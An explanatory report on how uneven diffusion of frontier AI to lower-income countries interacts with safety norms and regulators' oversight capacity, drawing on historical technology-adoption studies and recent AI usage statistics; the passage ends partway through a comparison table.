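# How the uneven global spread of frontier AI affects safety norms and oversight capacity

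## What has to spread for AI to be used safely everywhere?

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches countries at different times, and some then use it far more than others. A few companies in a handful of countries build the most capable systems, while people almost everywhere can open a chatbot on a phone. Each country also needs ways to supervise these systems, such as laws, inspectors and people who know how to test software. Building or borrowing these can take much longer than getting access to AI.

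*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given date, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, but it also includes specialised models and robots. Under both definitions, which systems count as frontier AI changes over time. A country that starts to use AI heavily in 2030 may well start with that year's models, which its regulators will have had no earlier chance to study.

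### Why economists treat AI as a general-purpose technology

A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the internet, is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. An ordinary invention raises productivity as it spreads, but adds little more once everyone who wants it has it. Each improvement to a general-purpose technology, and each new product based on it, gives people a reason to adopt it in another part of their work.

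Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, compared generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, with this definition. Their evidence on wide use varies widely between surveys. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose sample leans heavily towards large corporations, had reported 88 percent a few months earlier. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. The further inventions and the improvement are easier to identify. The inventions include coding agents and software that connects models to robots. Part of the improvement comes from cheaper hardware. A $299 graphics chip in 2024 did about fifty times as many calculations per second as a $349 chip in 2007.

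Baily and colleagues call the case "suggestive", and most of their adoption figures are American. The OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches much the same view and adds that the productivity gains may be slow to appear. Those doubts are mainly about the economic payoff, and supervisors face the consequences of a general-purpose technology well before economists settle that question. Wide use means that the health ministry, the central bank and the electoral commission all have to deal with AI in different forms, so no single agency can do for AI what an aviation authority does for aircraft. Continual improvement means that last year's test may cover a model that is no longer in use. Where local firms build new products on top of a model, some of the risk comes from products that the model's developer has never seen.

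### Access, use and oversight

A country can have access to a model for years before using it much, and years of heavy use can pass before anyone there is able to supervise it.

*Access* means that people in the country can reach or run the model. They need electricity, usually an internet connection, and either a provider willing to serve them or a copy they can download. Access does not guarantee use. In the "Global South", as Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses the term, about 66 percent of people have internet access, but only about 15 percent of working-age people used generative AI in early 2026. Skills, language and cost account for some of the difference. Elsewhere, the main barrier is getting online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's figures, estimated that 12 percent of all working-age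 Zambians used AI, compared with 34 percent of those who were online.

Counts of AI users give only a rough idea of when people and institutions begin to rely on AI for decisions with serious consequences, which is the date that matters for safety. Misra and colleagues start from the visits that Windows computers record to a list of AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and then adjust for phones and for people who own no computer. This method counts someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a civil servant who drafts benefit decisions with it all day as one user each, and it would probably miss a diagnostic tool inside a hospital's own software. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee a benefit. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes sharp differences in how well countries turn access into productivity, jobs and better public services.

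A country needs legal powers, staff, technical tools and access to AI systems and their records, which ordinary users seldom have, to check those systems and act on what it finds. Together, these can be called *oversight capacity*. A national strategy or an AI council may be a step towards this capacity but provide little of it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying that developers keep their commitments. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment covers published arrangements, so it cannot show how well they work under pressure.

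Even well-staffed regulators face a timing problem. When the United Nations (2026) presented the first report of its independent scientific panel on AI, it said that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until that evidence is settled.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Who can apply safeguards after a model's release depends largely on where the model runs.

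A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the provider can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for all its customers at once, or withdraw the model.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies and does not see how people use them on their own machines. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to keep, add to or remove its safeguards.

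The same model can reach people both as downloadable weights and through a hosted service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its flagship model in January 2025 under a licence that lets others adapt and build on it, and it also runs a free chatbot on its own servers. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times higher than in other regions, and raises the concern that open systems can spread widely with limited oversight. Microsoft competes in this market, which is a reason to read the concern with some care. Its estimates rest largely on visits to AI sites and apps, so the African figure probably reflects use of the free chatbot more than downloaded copies. Another company can also download open weights and sell access from its own servers. As the host, it can monitor or shut down that service, but it cannot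 control anyone else's copy.

When an AI model is hosted, the provider controls the safeguards, and the provider is often abroad. A health ministry in Lusaka cannot inspect a foreign company's records unless a law or contract allows it or the company agrees. The company may also change the model or leave the market without asking the ministry. Open weights give the ministry a fixed copy that its own engineers can test for as long as they like, which a hosted service usually does not. The value of this copy depends on whether the ministry has the engineers and computers to test it.

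### A hospital adopts a diagnostic assistant

Safety practices, safety norms and oversight capacity are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a district hospital buys an AI assistant that reads chest X-rays and marks the ones that may show tuberculosis. Such a purchase is likely. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) says that AI is already speeding up medical screening in developing countries, and it recommends starting with existing tools, including those that help doctors with diagnosis.

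Before selling the assistant, the developer tests it, perhaps on images from hospitals in rich countries. This hospital's X-ray machine is older and its patients have a different mix of illnesses, so the radiologist runs the assistant alongside the doctors for a month and compares the results. Both tests are *safety practices*, things developers or deployers do to prevent harm. Monitoring the assistant's errors after the trial would be another. These practices don't require a regulator, but they may not last. If the trial was one careful radiologist's idea, it may never happen again after that radiologist takes another job.

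Some weeks later the assistant passes an X-ray as clear, and the patient turns out to have advanced tuberculosis. Under the World Internet Conference's definition, this is an AI incident if the failure led, directly or indirectly, to injury. Whether anyone outside the ward hears of it depends on what the staff expect of one another. If doctors expect one another to record such a miss and to tell the developer and the ministry, the hospital has a *safety norm*, a shared expectation that a safety practice will be followed. That expectation may come from a statute, a professional code or simply how people in that hospital behave, but a reporting law that every doctor ignores does not establish a norm in practice. The norm keeps the practice going when the staff change.

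Now suppose that a dozen hospitals report similar misses. Someone has to notice the pattern, get access to the assistant or its records, work out how often it fails and on which patients, and order the hospitals to stop using it. A country that can do all this has oversight capacity, at least for this product. A ministry without analysts would collect reports it couldn't interpret, and one without legal power could only raise the problem with the developer. If there is no reporting norm, even a well-equipped ministry may not learn that anything is wrong.

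The kind of model matters again when the assistant is withdrawn. The provider of a hosted model can switch it off in all twelve hospitals on the same day, whether or not the ministry has asked. If each hospital runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the order has to reach every hospital, and each has to obey it.

The World Bank advises governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to apply existing laws where markets do not protect people well enough. The hospital would then rely first on the developer's practices and the profession's norms, and on ordinary medical and consumer law where those fall short. This is sensible advice for a government that cannot afford a new agency, but it gives patients only as much protection as the existing health regulator can enforce.

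### Which countries count as lower-income

The World Bank sorts economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income groups by gross national income per person, converted to US dollars by a method that smooths out short-term swings in exchange rates. It updates the list every July. The current list covers 218 economies and runs to the end of June 2027, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). *Lower-income countries* means the low-income and lower-middle-income groups together, except where a source groups countries differently. These two groups cover economies with national income below $4,636 per person a year, which is where the upper-middle group starts, according to Jordan News' *World Bank Upgrades Jordan to Upper-Middle-Income Country Status*.

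Countries move between income groups for reasons that may have little to do with technology or government. In July 2026, Viet Nam and the Philippines moved up to upper-middle income after years of growth. Jordan moved up mainly because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought. Togo left the low-income group chiefly because a census lowered its population estimate, according to the World Bank. These changes don't show whether a ministry can test an AI system, but they can shift an average for "lower-income countries" from one year to the next because the group's membership has changed.

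Data on AI use are often grouped under other headings, the *Global North* and the *Global South*. These are loose names for richer and poorer parts of the world, and no single official list defines them. The United Nations makes a similar division between developed and developing economies. *Country classification*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, counts as developing all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Oceania's islands, and Asia apart from Israel, Japan and South Korea. The developing group therefore includes Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, although all three have high incomes.

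The groupings therefore differ enough to mislead. Microsoft's averages for the North, the South and the world imply that its South holds about four-fifths of the world's working-age people. A group that large must include many people in upper-middle-income countries such as China and Brazil. If it also followed the UN division, it would combine Rwanda, where Misra and colleagues put AI use at about 6 percent of working-age people, with the United Arab Emirates, at 59 percent. Average AI use in the Global South is probably higher than in lower-income countries, and it is a poor guide to use in the poorest of them.

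### The gap between two dates

The World Bank reports that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The comparison is loose because it switches from lower-income to middle-income countries, and from when a technology arrived to where its web traffic came from. It also covers only the spread of AI itself and doesn't show when countries gained people able to supervise it.

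A country's *oversight lag* is the number of years from when a technology comes into substantial use there to when the country can oversee it. Suppose a country's hospitals come to depend on diagnostic AI in 2028, but its regulator can't test such a product and order it withdrawn until 2036, a lag of eight years. If the technology had spread at the slower pace of the past, the hospitals might not have depended on it until 2038, two years after the regulator was ready. Faster spread helps patients sooner, but unless the regulator speeds up too, it also exposes them for eight years to products the regulator can't test and withdraw.

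If AI use spreads faster than the use of earlier technologies did, oversight might spread faster too. A parliament can copy another country's law in one session, and a hosted model comes with its provider's safeguards already running. But inspectors take years to train, and a ministry has to find the money to pay them every year after that.

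## How long did earlier technologies take to reach poorer countries?

Economists have tracked the spread of electricity, cars, telephones and dozens of other technologies across countries, some of them over two hundred years. They distinguish the time a technology takes to arrive in a country from the further time before people there use it as heavily as people in rich countries do. The delay in arrival has shrunk from decades to a few years, but the gap in use has mostly remained.

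### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Farmers in Iowa began planting hybrid corn earlier than farmers in Alabama, and once they had started they also switched faster. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain such differences across the United States. In almost every area, the share of corn land under hybrid seed traced an S. It rose slowly while a few farmers tried the new seed, then quickly, and then levelled off as the last of them changed over. Griliches described each area's S with a logistic curve:

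S(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(q + rt)))

*S* is the share in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *r* is the speed of the switch, and *q* moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its ceiling when *t* equals −*q*/*r*. With three numbers for each area, Griliches could ask separately why some areas started late, why some moved slowly and why some stopped at a lower ceiling. The late starts had a lot to do with suppliers, because breeders first had to develop hybrids that suited local conditions and seed companies then had to start selling there.

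*Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) reviews several explanations economists have given for why adoption of a technology starts slowly and then speeds up. In one, people learn about the technology only from those who already use it, so news spreads slowly while there are few users. In another, everybody knows about the technology, but firms differ in what adoption would cost or earn them, so they adopt it at different times.

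The S-curve works well for the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology, but this share is harder to compare across countries. Counting adopters takes surveys of individual farms and firms, which few countries have carried out over long periods. A count of adopters also doesn't measure how much each of them uses the technology. A company counts once whether one of its workers has a computer or all of them do. Yet in cotton mills around 1910, differences in how intensively each country used its spindles and looms accounted for most of the differences in productivity.

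To get around both problems, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn collected national totals instead. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes their Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology data, which cover 104 technologies in 161 countries over about two centuries, ending in 2003. Most entries count machines, such as tractors, or output, such as tonnes of steel from a particular kind of furnace. Researchers usually divide these totals by population or gross domestic product (GDP), which gives a single measure of how widely and how intensively a technology is used. Card payments per person, for example, equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder.

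The S-curve fits these totals badly. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito tested it on an early version of the data and could judge the fit for 3,921 technology-country pairs. Comin and Mestieri report that it failed in 53 percent of them. The most common reason was that the ceiling on use, which the S-curve assumes is fixed, kept rising. The area of corn land limits the use of hybrid seed, but nothing similar limits the number of card payments or tonnes of air freight. In other cases the curve sloped downward, as it did for cars per person in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars.

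### One curve in different positions

Suppose we plot electricity output over time for the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya, using a logarithmic scale. The four lines have much the same shape. They rise steeply, then bend and climb more gently, and they look like copies of one curve that someone has slid sideways and down by different amounts. Comin and Hobijn built their method on this resemblance. In its simplest form, the curve is

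y = v + gt + c ln(t − τ − D) + ε

where *y* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in a country in year *t*, and *τ* is the year of its invention. *D* is the adoption lag, which slides the curve to the right. *v* moves it up or down and reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. The trend *g* and the bend *c* belong to the technology and are the same in every country, and *ε* is whatever the curve fails to capture.

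Economists estimate *D* from the bend in the curve. The logarithm grows by *c*/5 a year when a technology has been in a country for five years, and by only *c*/50 a year after fifty. If growth in use is still slowing sharply in one country but has become steady in another, the technology probably reached the first country more recently. This method works even when nobody recorded the first arrival, provided the data include some of the curved part.

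The gap caused by a late start also shrinks over time, whereas the gap caused by a difference in *v* is permanent. If a technology reaches one country 10 years after its invention and an otherwise identical country 40 years after, the later country trails by 0.92*c* on the logarithmic scale 60 years after the invention. After 200 years, it trails by only 0.17*c*.

The 2008 draft of Comin and Hobijn's main paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimates that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. It infers these dates from bends in each country's merchant tonnage curve. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the lags range from 25 to 171 years. The ships are estimated to have reached Japan later than Argentina, but Japan went on to use them more heavily, so its curve lies further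 to the right and higher.

*D* is roughly an average delay across the first version of a technology and the improved versions that follow, and the method assumes that this delay is constant. These dates therefore don't mark when the first steamship arrived. Japan, for example, had a few steamships by the late 1850s. Japan's curve also fits poorly because the Second World War destroyed almost its entire merchant fleet.

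The full equation also accounts for income. Richer countries buy more of most things, and their higher wages make most things more expensive to produce, so a simple comparison would not separate the effects of wealth from a country's tendency to use a particular technology. In the later studies, researchers estimate *g* and *c* from a few countries with long records, mainly the United States, Britain and France, and apply those estimates to all the others. They express each country's intensity relative to the average of 17 rich countries.

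In Comin and Mestieri's calibration, a 1 percent rise in intensity goes with about 4.6 percent more output from the technology, other things equal. A relative intensity of 50 percent therefore does not mean half as many telephones per person. The percentages are useful for comparing technologies, but much less useful for counting users.

### Usage lags

The usage lag is a simpler measure that needs no model. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, defined it as how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as much as a given country did at the time. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo give an example in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). Vietnam's usage lag for personal computers was 14 years in 1994, when it reached the level the United States had in 1980. They describe this level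 as computers per person, but their chart divides computers by GDP, which makes a poor country look closer to the leader than it would per person.

Usage lags for older technologies can be much longer. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, when Ford sold its first Model T. Countries that were more than 50 years behind in electricity in 1970 didn't produce enough to keep one 60-watt bulb lit per person.

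The usage lag, which changes from year to year, reflects light use as well as late arrival, so it is often the more useful number for planning oversight. One weakness is that when a country's use is lower than anything in the American records, researchers can only say that the lag exceeds a certain number of years. In 2002, internet use in 51 of 123 countries was below any level seen in the United States since web browsers appeared in 1993. Another weakness is that the United States is not always the leader. In 2000, 28 countries already used mobile phones more than Americans did, so their lags were negative.

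### Three sets of estimates

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. An earlier draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. In that draft, the lag between invention and adoption was about four years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend toward faster adoption began long before the internet.

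*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and estimated how intensively each technology was used as well as when it arrived. The estimated average lag is 42 years, and the average relative intensity is 47 percent.

Fink and colleagues then added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G), for a total of 31 technologies in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity of 53 percent. The 53 percent, which they present as the figure for developing economies, appears to be the average of all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 for advanced economies, whose average is 100 percent by definition. A regression in the same paper that separates the two groups gives about 44 percent for developing economies. The same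 correction would lower Comin and Mestieri's 47 percent to roughly 36 percent.

"Developing" is also a broad term here. Fink and colleagues count 17 economies as advanced, the same ones that Comin and Mestieri call Western, and group all the others together. The second group includes Spain, South Korea and Singapore, so its averages probably understate how long technologies took to reach low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

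The table below gives estimates from Fink and colleagues for six of the technologies. Intensity is relative to advanced economies. Both averages cover all countries with a usable estimate, including rich ones, so the developing economies' own intensity is further from 100 percent than the average shown.

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries | Mean adoption lag (years) | Mean relative intensity |
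|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G | 2009 | 32 | 2 | 135% |

The internet reached countries eight times as fast as electricity did, but they used it no more intensively relative to the rich world. On average, the intensity of internet use was about 44% of the rich-world level (−0.83 in logarithms).

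WIPO's six-year average is much shorter than the World Bank's estimate that the internet took 20 years to reach lower-income countries. The WIPO average includes rich countries, but that can't explain the whole gap, because 99 percent of its internet estimates are 10 years or less. Much of the rest must come from differences in the starting date, the definition of "arrival" and the set of countries with usable data. Comparing lags within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

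### Arrival has converged, but depth of use mostly has not

Comin and Mestieri tested for trends by relating each lag to the year the technology was invented. On their fitted lines, the typical lag for a technology invented in 1820 was about 37 years in Western countries and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years, so the gap had shrunk from about four decades to three or four years. An earlier version of their work found the same pattern when they looked only at the poorest tenth or fifth of countries.

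Relative intensity moved the other way, falling outside the West by about 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. Comin and Mestieri call this divergence. In seven alternative versions of their estimates, which relax the assumption of a common bend or change the treatment of income, the decline ranges from 0.37 to 0.89 percent a year.

The evidence that poorer countries failed to catch up in intensity is stronger than the evidence that they are still falling further behind. Average intensity in the same data is 83 percent for spinning spindles and 75 percent for steam and motor ships, the two oldest technologies. It falls to 34 percent for the telephone and 27 percent for the car, both from the late nineteenth century, then rises to 55 percent for personal computers and 47 percent for the internet. Comin and Mestieri find that a steady decline fits somewhat better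 than a single drop around 1860, but Fink and colleagues find no clear trend in developing economies' intensity over the whole period once the newer technologies are included.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) reports that within a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The apparent conflict with Comin and Mestieri arises because the 2006 paper follows each technology through time, while Comin and Mestieri compare the gaps that remain in the long run for older and newer technologies. A country that gets telephones late catches up for decades because its use is growing quickly while growth in the leading countries has already slowed. The effect of the late start eventually fades, leaving the difference in how intensively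 countries use the technology.

That remaining difference has widened the income gap between Western countries and the rest of the world. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times by 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimated how late technologies arrived in each country and how intensively they were used, and a model of economic growth based on those estimates reproduced about three quarters of the increase. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level and only made technologies arrive faster, relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

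### How much depends on the technology, and how much on the country

How long a technology takes to arrive depends more on the technology than on the country, though some countries are slower across the board. In the WIPO data, differences between technologies alone account for 58 percent of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries alone account for 28 percent. Together they explain 72 percent, because the two overlap when researchers have data on different technologies in different countries. Comin and Hobijn found a similar split in their draft, with 66 percent for technologies alone, 30 percent for countries alone and 83 percent for both. Anyone applying these lags to AI therefore has to decide first which earlier technology it most resembles.

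Countries can also catch up or fall behind within a few decades. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often got technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but got those invented afterwards about as early as rich countries. Latin America went from faster than average to slower over the same period. Sub-Saharan Africa still gets technologies late, but the delay has shrunk. The telegraph arrived there 30 years after the world average and the telephone 10 years after, while the newest technologies the draft covers came a year or two late.

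Gaps in use have been more persistent. Comin and colleagues found that the countries furthest behind the United States in electricity in 1950 also tended to be the furthest behind in personal computers in 2002. The only clear exceptions were Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which had been 36 to 48 years behind in electricity but were at most five years behind in computers. All four had grown rich in between, which fits the study's finding that usage lags were closely linked to income for every technology it covered.

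### Does the pattern break with mobile networks?

The 4G row in the table appears to show a reversal, with poorer countries using a new technology more intensively than rich ones. Fink and colleagues call this leapfrogging, where countries that never built many landlines go straight to mobile. Their estimates for 2G and 3G, at 110 and 98 percent, also fit this explanation. For technologies invented after 1990, they find that developing economies' relative intensity of use rises by about 1.2 percent with each later year of invention.

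All of the post-1990 technologies in their data are mobile networks, and the figures for them count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people with no phone. These figures measure access, while the other rows in the table measure something closer to use. Coverage also can't exceed the whole population, so rich countries can't pull ahead once their networks are complete. The 135 percent is good evidence that companies built 4G networks quickly in poorer countries, but it is very weak evidence of how much people there used them.

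The internet figure may be out of date, because it appears to rest on the CHAT series, which end in 2003, four years before the first iPhone. The model projects a long-run level from those early years, and cheap smartphones may since have raised use in poorer countries by more than it projected. It remains unclear whether digital technologies have closed the gap in depth of use, since the coverage data don't measure use and the internet data are two decades old.

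Fink and colleagues also report that convergence in arrival reverses for mobile networks, with lags falling by 7.0 percent a year in advanced economies and 5.4 percent in developing ones. They advise caution because the figure for advanced economies rests on 12 observations. Its standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the difference between the two groups, so the result gives no real reason to think that convergence in arrival has ended.

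### Which countries and technologies are missing

Researchers discard the estimate for a technology in a given country if it is too imprecise or implies that the technology arrived long before it was invented. This leaves only 57 percent of the WIPO estimates, compared with 65 percent in Comin and Mestieri's study. The share kept varies greatly by technology, from 43 of 45 estimates for the internet to 23 of 110 for 2G, where the data begin nine years after the first network opened and probably miss much of the curve's bend.

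The test is also loose for recent technologies. Fink and colleagues accept an arrival date up to ten years before invention, to allow for error. That margin hardly matters for ships with lags of more than a century, but it is longer than the internet's average lag. At least a tenth of the usable 4G estimates put the network's arrival before its invention, so a mean lag of two years is best read as "almost at once".

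All three studies look at technologies that became widely used. Comin and Mestieri chose theirs partly for broad coverage of rich and poor countries, and Fink and colleagues included only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. A technology that spread through rich countries but never reached most poor ones was unlikely to be included. The averages describe how long successful technologies took, so they may be too optimistic for a technology whose success in poorer countries is still uncertain.

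The poorest countries also have the least data. The WIPO data cover about 30 technologies for each advanced economy and 12 for each African one. Comin and Hobijn note that their method did not work in some African countries that had been through decolonisation or civil war, because technology use there did not follow the expected curve. Those states probably also had trouble supervising new technologies. None of the three studies measures that supervision; CHAT, for example, records how many cars a country had but not whether anyone inspected them.

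## How fast is AI spreading to lower-income countries now?

About one in six working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than one in four in the Global North. Both shares have grown by about a quarter since the first half of 2025. Most of the figures come from companies that sell AI, and they are least reliable for the poorest countries.

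### A wider gap and a steady ratio

Microsoft's series estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported the latest figures, which were released in September 2026. The earlier figures are in Microsoft's own reports.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
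| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft wrote that AI adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. It was comparing percentage points, with adoption rising by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the next quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South, but the difference could be due to rounding.

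The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. In January 2026, Microsoft listed the ten economies with the largest gains in percentage points, and all ten were high-income. Four months later it ranked economies by percentage growth since June 2025, and the top fifteen included Laos, Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia. The share of people using AI had grown by 25 percent in Cambodia and 19 percent in the United States. But Cambodia had started from 4.6 percent, so it gained about one percentage point, compared with five in the United States.

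The steady ratio means that AI use in the South is growing at nearly the same proportional rate as in the North, even though the gap is widening. Because the South has so many more people, Microsoft's averages also imply that roughly two thirds of all AI users live there, as do roughly two thirds of the users added since early 2025. The widening gap therefore doesn't mean that regulators in Dhaka or Nairobi have plenty of time, since the number of people using AI in their own country matters more to their work than how far it trails Norway in adoption.

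The ratio could be steady for two reasons. The South may be on the same S-curve as the North but have started later, so that the ratio stays constant while use is low everywhere and falls as the North approaches its ceiling. Or the South may be heading for a lower ceiling, and the ratio could stay where it is permanently. If both were on the same logistic curve towards 100 percent, the North's growth implies that the South should have risen from 13.1 percent to about 17.0 percent by the second quarter of 2026. It reached 16.2 percent, and the shortfall is larger if the shared ceiling is below 100 percent. This is only weak evidence that the South's problem is more than a late start, because it rests on four figures covering little more than a year.

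By the same figures, usage in the South lags the North by more than a year, since the South's 16.2 percent is still below the lowest level in the North's series. The series is too short to show the full length of the lag.

### Lower-income countries within the South

Rates vary widely around the southern average. For the first half of 2025, Misra and colleagues put India at 14.2 percent, a little above the average. They put Egypt at 12.5 percent, Pakistan at 9.7 percent, Kenya at 7.8 percent and Bangladesh at 6.5 percent.

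Many African countries have no separate estimate of AI use in the 2025 data. Misra and colleagues had enough data to estimate use individually in 111 of their 147 economies and gave the rest regional averages. The averages cover Africa's two most populous countries, Nigeria and Ethiopia. Nigeria has the same figure as Niger, Ghana and Mali, 8.7 percent, although its GDP per person is about two and a half times Niger's. Ethiopia has the same figure as Tanzania and Uganda, 6.4 percent.

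These regional averages can mislead badly when combined with national statistics. Dividing East Africa's average by the small share of Burundians who are online implies that 55 percent of Burundi's internet users use AI, a higher rate than in France. It is much more likely that the share of Burundians who use AI is below the regional average.

Even a country with its own estimate may not have a very firm one. Microsoft sees mostly Windows computers, and it has to get from there to a whole population that may rely on phones. In simplified form, the calculation is

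AI user share = share of Windows users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × mobile factor

Misra and colleagues calculate the share of Windows users only from people who spend at least 90 minutes a month on the computer, because very light users would lower the figure. They blend the national figure with the global average where unusually few people let Microsoft collect usage data, as in parts of Europe.

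The computer term matters most for poor countries. Misra and colleagues rescale computers per working-age person so that the country with the fewest gets a value of 0.1 and a country near the top gets 1. The minimum of 0.1 keeps the lowest country's estimated AI use from being zero, but it also means that a country with three computers for every hundred working-age people counts as if it had at least ten. This probably raises the estimates for the poorest countries.

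The mobile factor, which is based on each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, may lower the estimates. Where that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Misra and colleagues use the regional average instead, which may leave out some users in countries where nearly everyone goes online by phone. They also assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use, which they acknowledge is difficult to check. It is hard to tell which of these errors is larger. The trend within a country is probably more reliable than the level, since most of the adjustments change slowly.

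### How much of the gap comes from internet access

Misra and colleagues looked at the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates. On average, 9 percent of working-age people there used AI, compared with 17 percent across the broader set. But among people who were online, the average was 23 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other economies. They concluded that the main barrier in these places is access, and that people who get online want AI as much as people elsewhere.

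Microsoft's later figures for the North and South support a weaker version of this. In the first quarter of 2026, about 31 percent of internet users in the North used AI, against 23 percent in the South. Microsoft also reports how many people have basic digital skills, 70 percent in the North and 48 percent in the South. Among those people, the rates of AI use were about 39 and 32 percent. The North's overall lead of 1.79 to 1 can be split into three factors:

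1.37 (internet access) × 1.06 (digital skills among people online) × 1.23 (AI use among people with those skills) ≈ 1.79

On a logarithmic scale, internet access makes up a little over half of the gap and basic skills about a tenth. The remaining third or so is a difference in AI use among people who already have both. These shares are rough because the data on access and skills cover different years and age groups from the data on AI.

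The two comparisons differ partly because Misra and colleagues measured their 15 economies against all the others, many of them middle-income, and gave small and large countries equal weight. Where few people are online, internet users are also likely to be richer and better educated than the average citizen. Misra and colleagues warn that people who come online later may take up AI more slowly. The minimum value for computers may also overstate AI use among internet users in these 15 economies, because it raises the estimated number of AI users but not the number of internet users.

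Language probably explains part of the remaining gap in AI use. South Korea had the largest rise in AI use in the second half of 2025, which Microsoft links to models' improved Korean. On a benchmark drawn from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, once OpenAI's best free model, scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. The share of Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to more than 40 percent a year later. But the government was also promoting AI at the time, and a craze for images in the style of Studio Ghibli's animation brought in millions of first-time users, so no one can say how much of the rise was due to language.

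Koreans were also already online and could afford the service. A model that became fluent in Hausa or Khmer would help only people who have a phone and a data plan. Price matters too. Microsoft attributes some of DeepSeek's popularity in Africa to its free chatbot, which needs no credit card, and some to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei.

### Use per person

Total use per person is a better measure of how heavily a country uses AI than the number of users. Comin and Hobijn used a similar measure for older technologies.

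Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude chatbot, publishes an *AI Usage Index* that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A value of 1 means that a country's use is proportional to its working-age population. In the September 2025 report, a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person had about 0.7 percent higher use per person. At that rate, ten times the GDP per person goes with about five times the use per person.

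The table compares some of the index values Anthropic published that month with Misra and colleagues' estimates of the share of people using any generative AI tool in the first half of 2025. Nigeria's share is the regional average.

| Country | GDP per person | Share of people using AI | Claude index |
|---|---|---|---|
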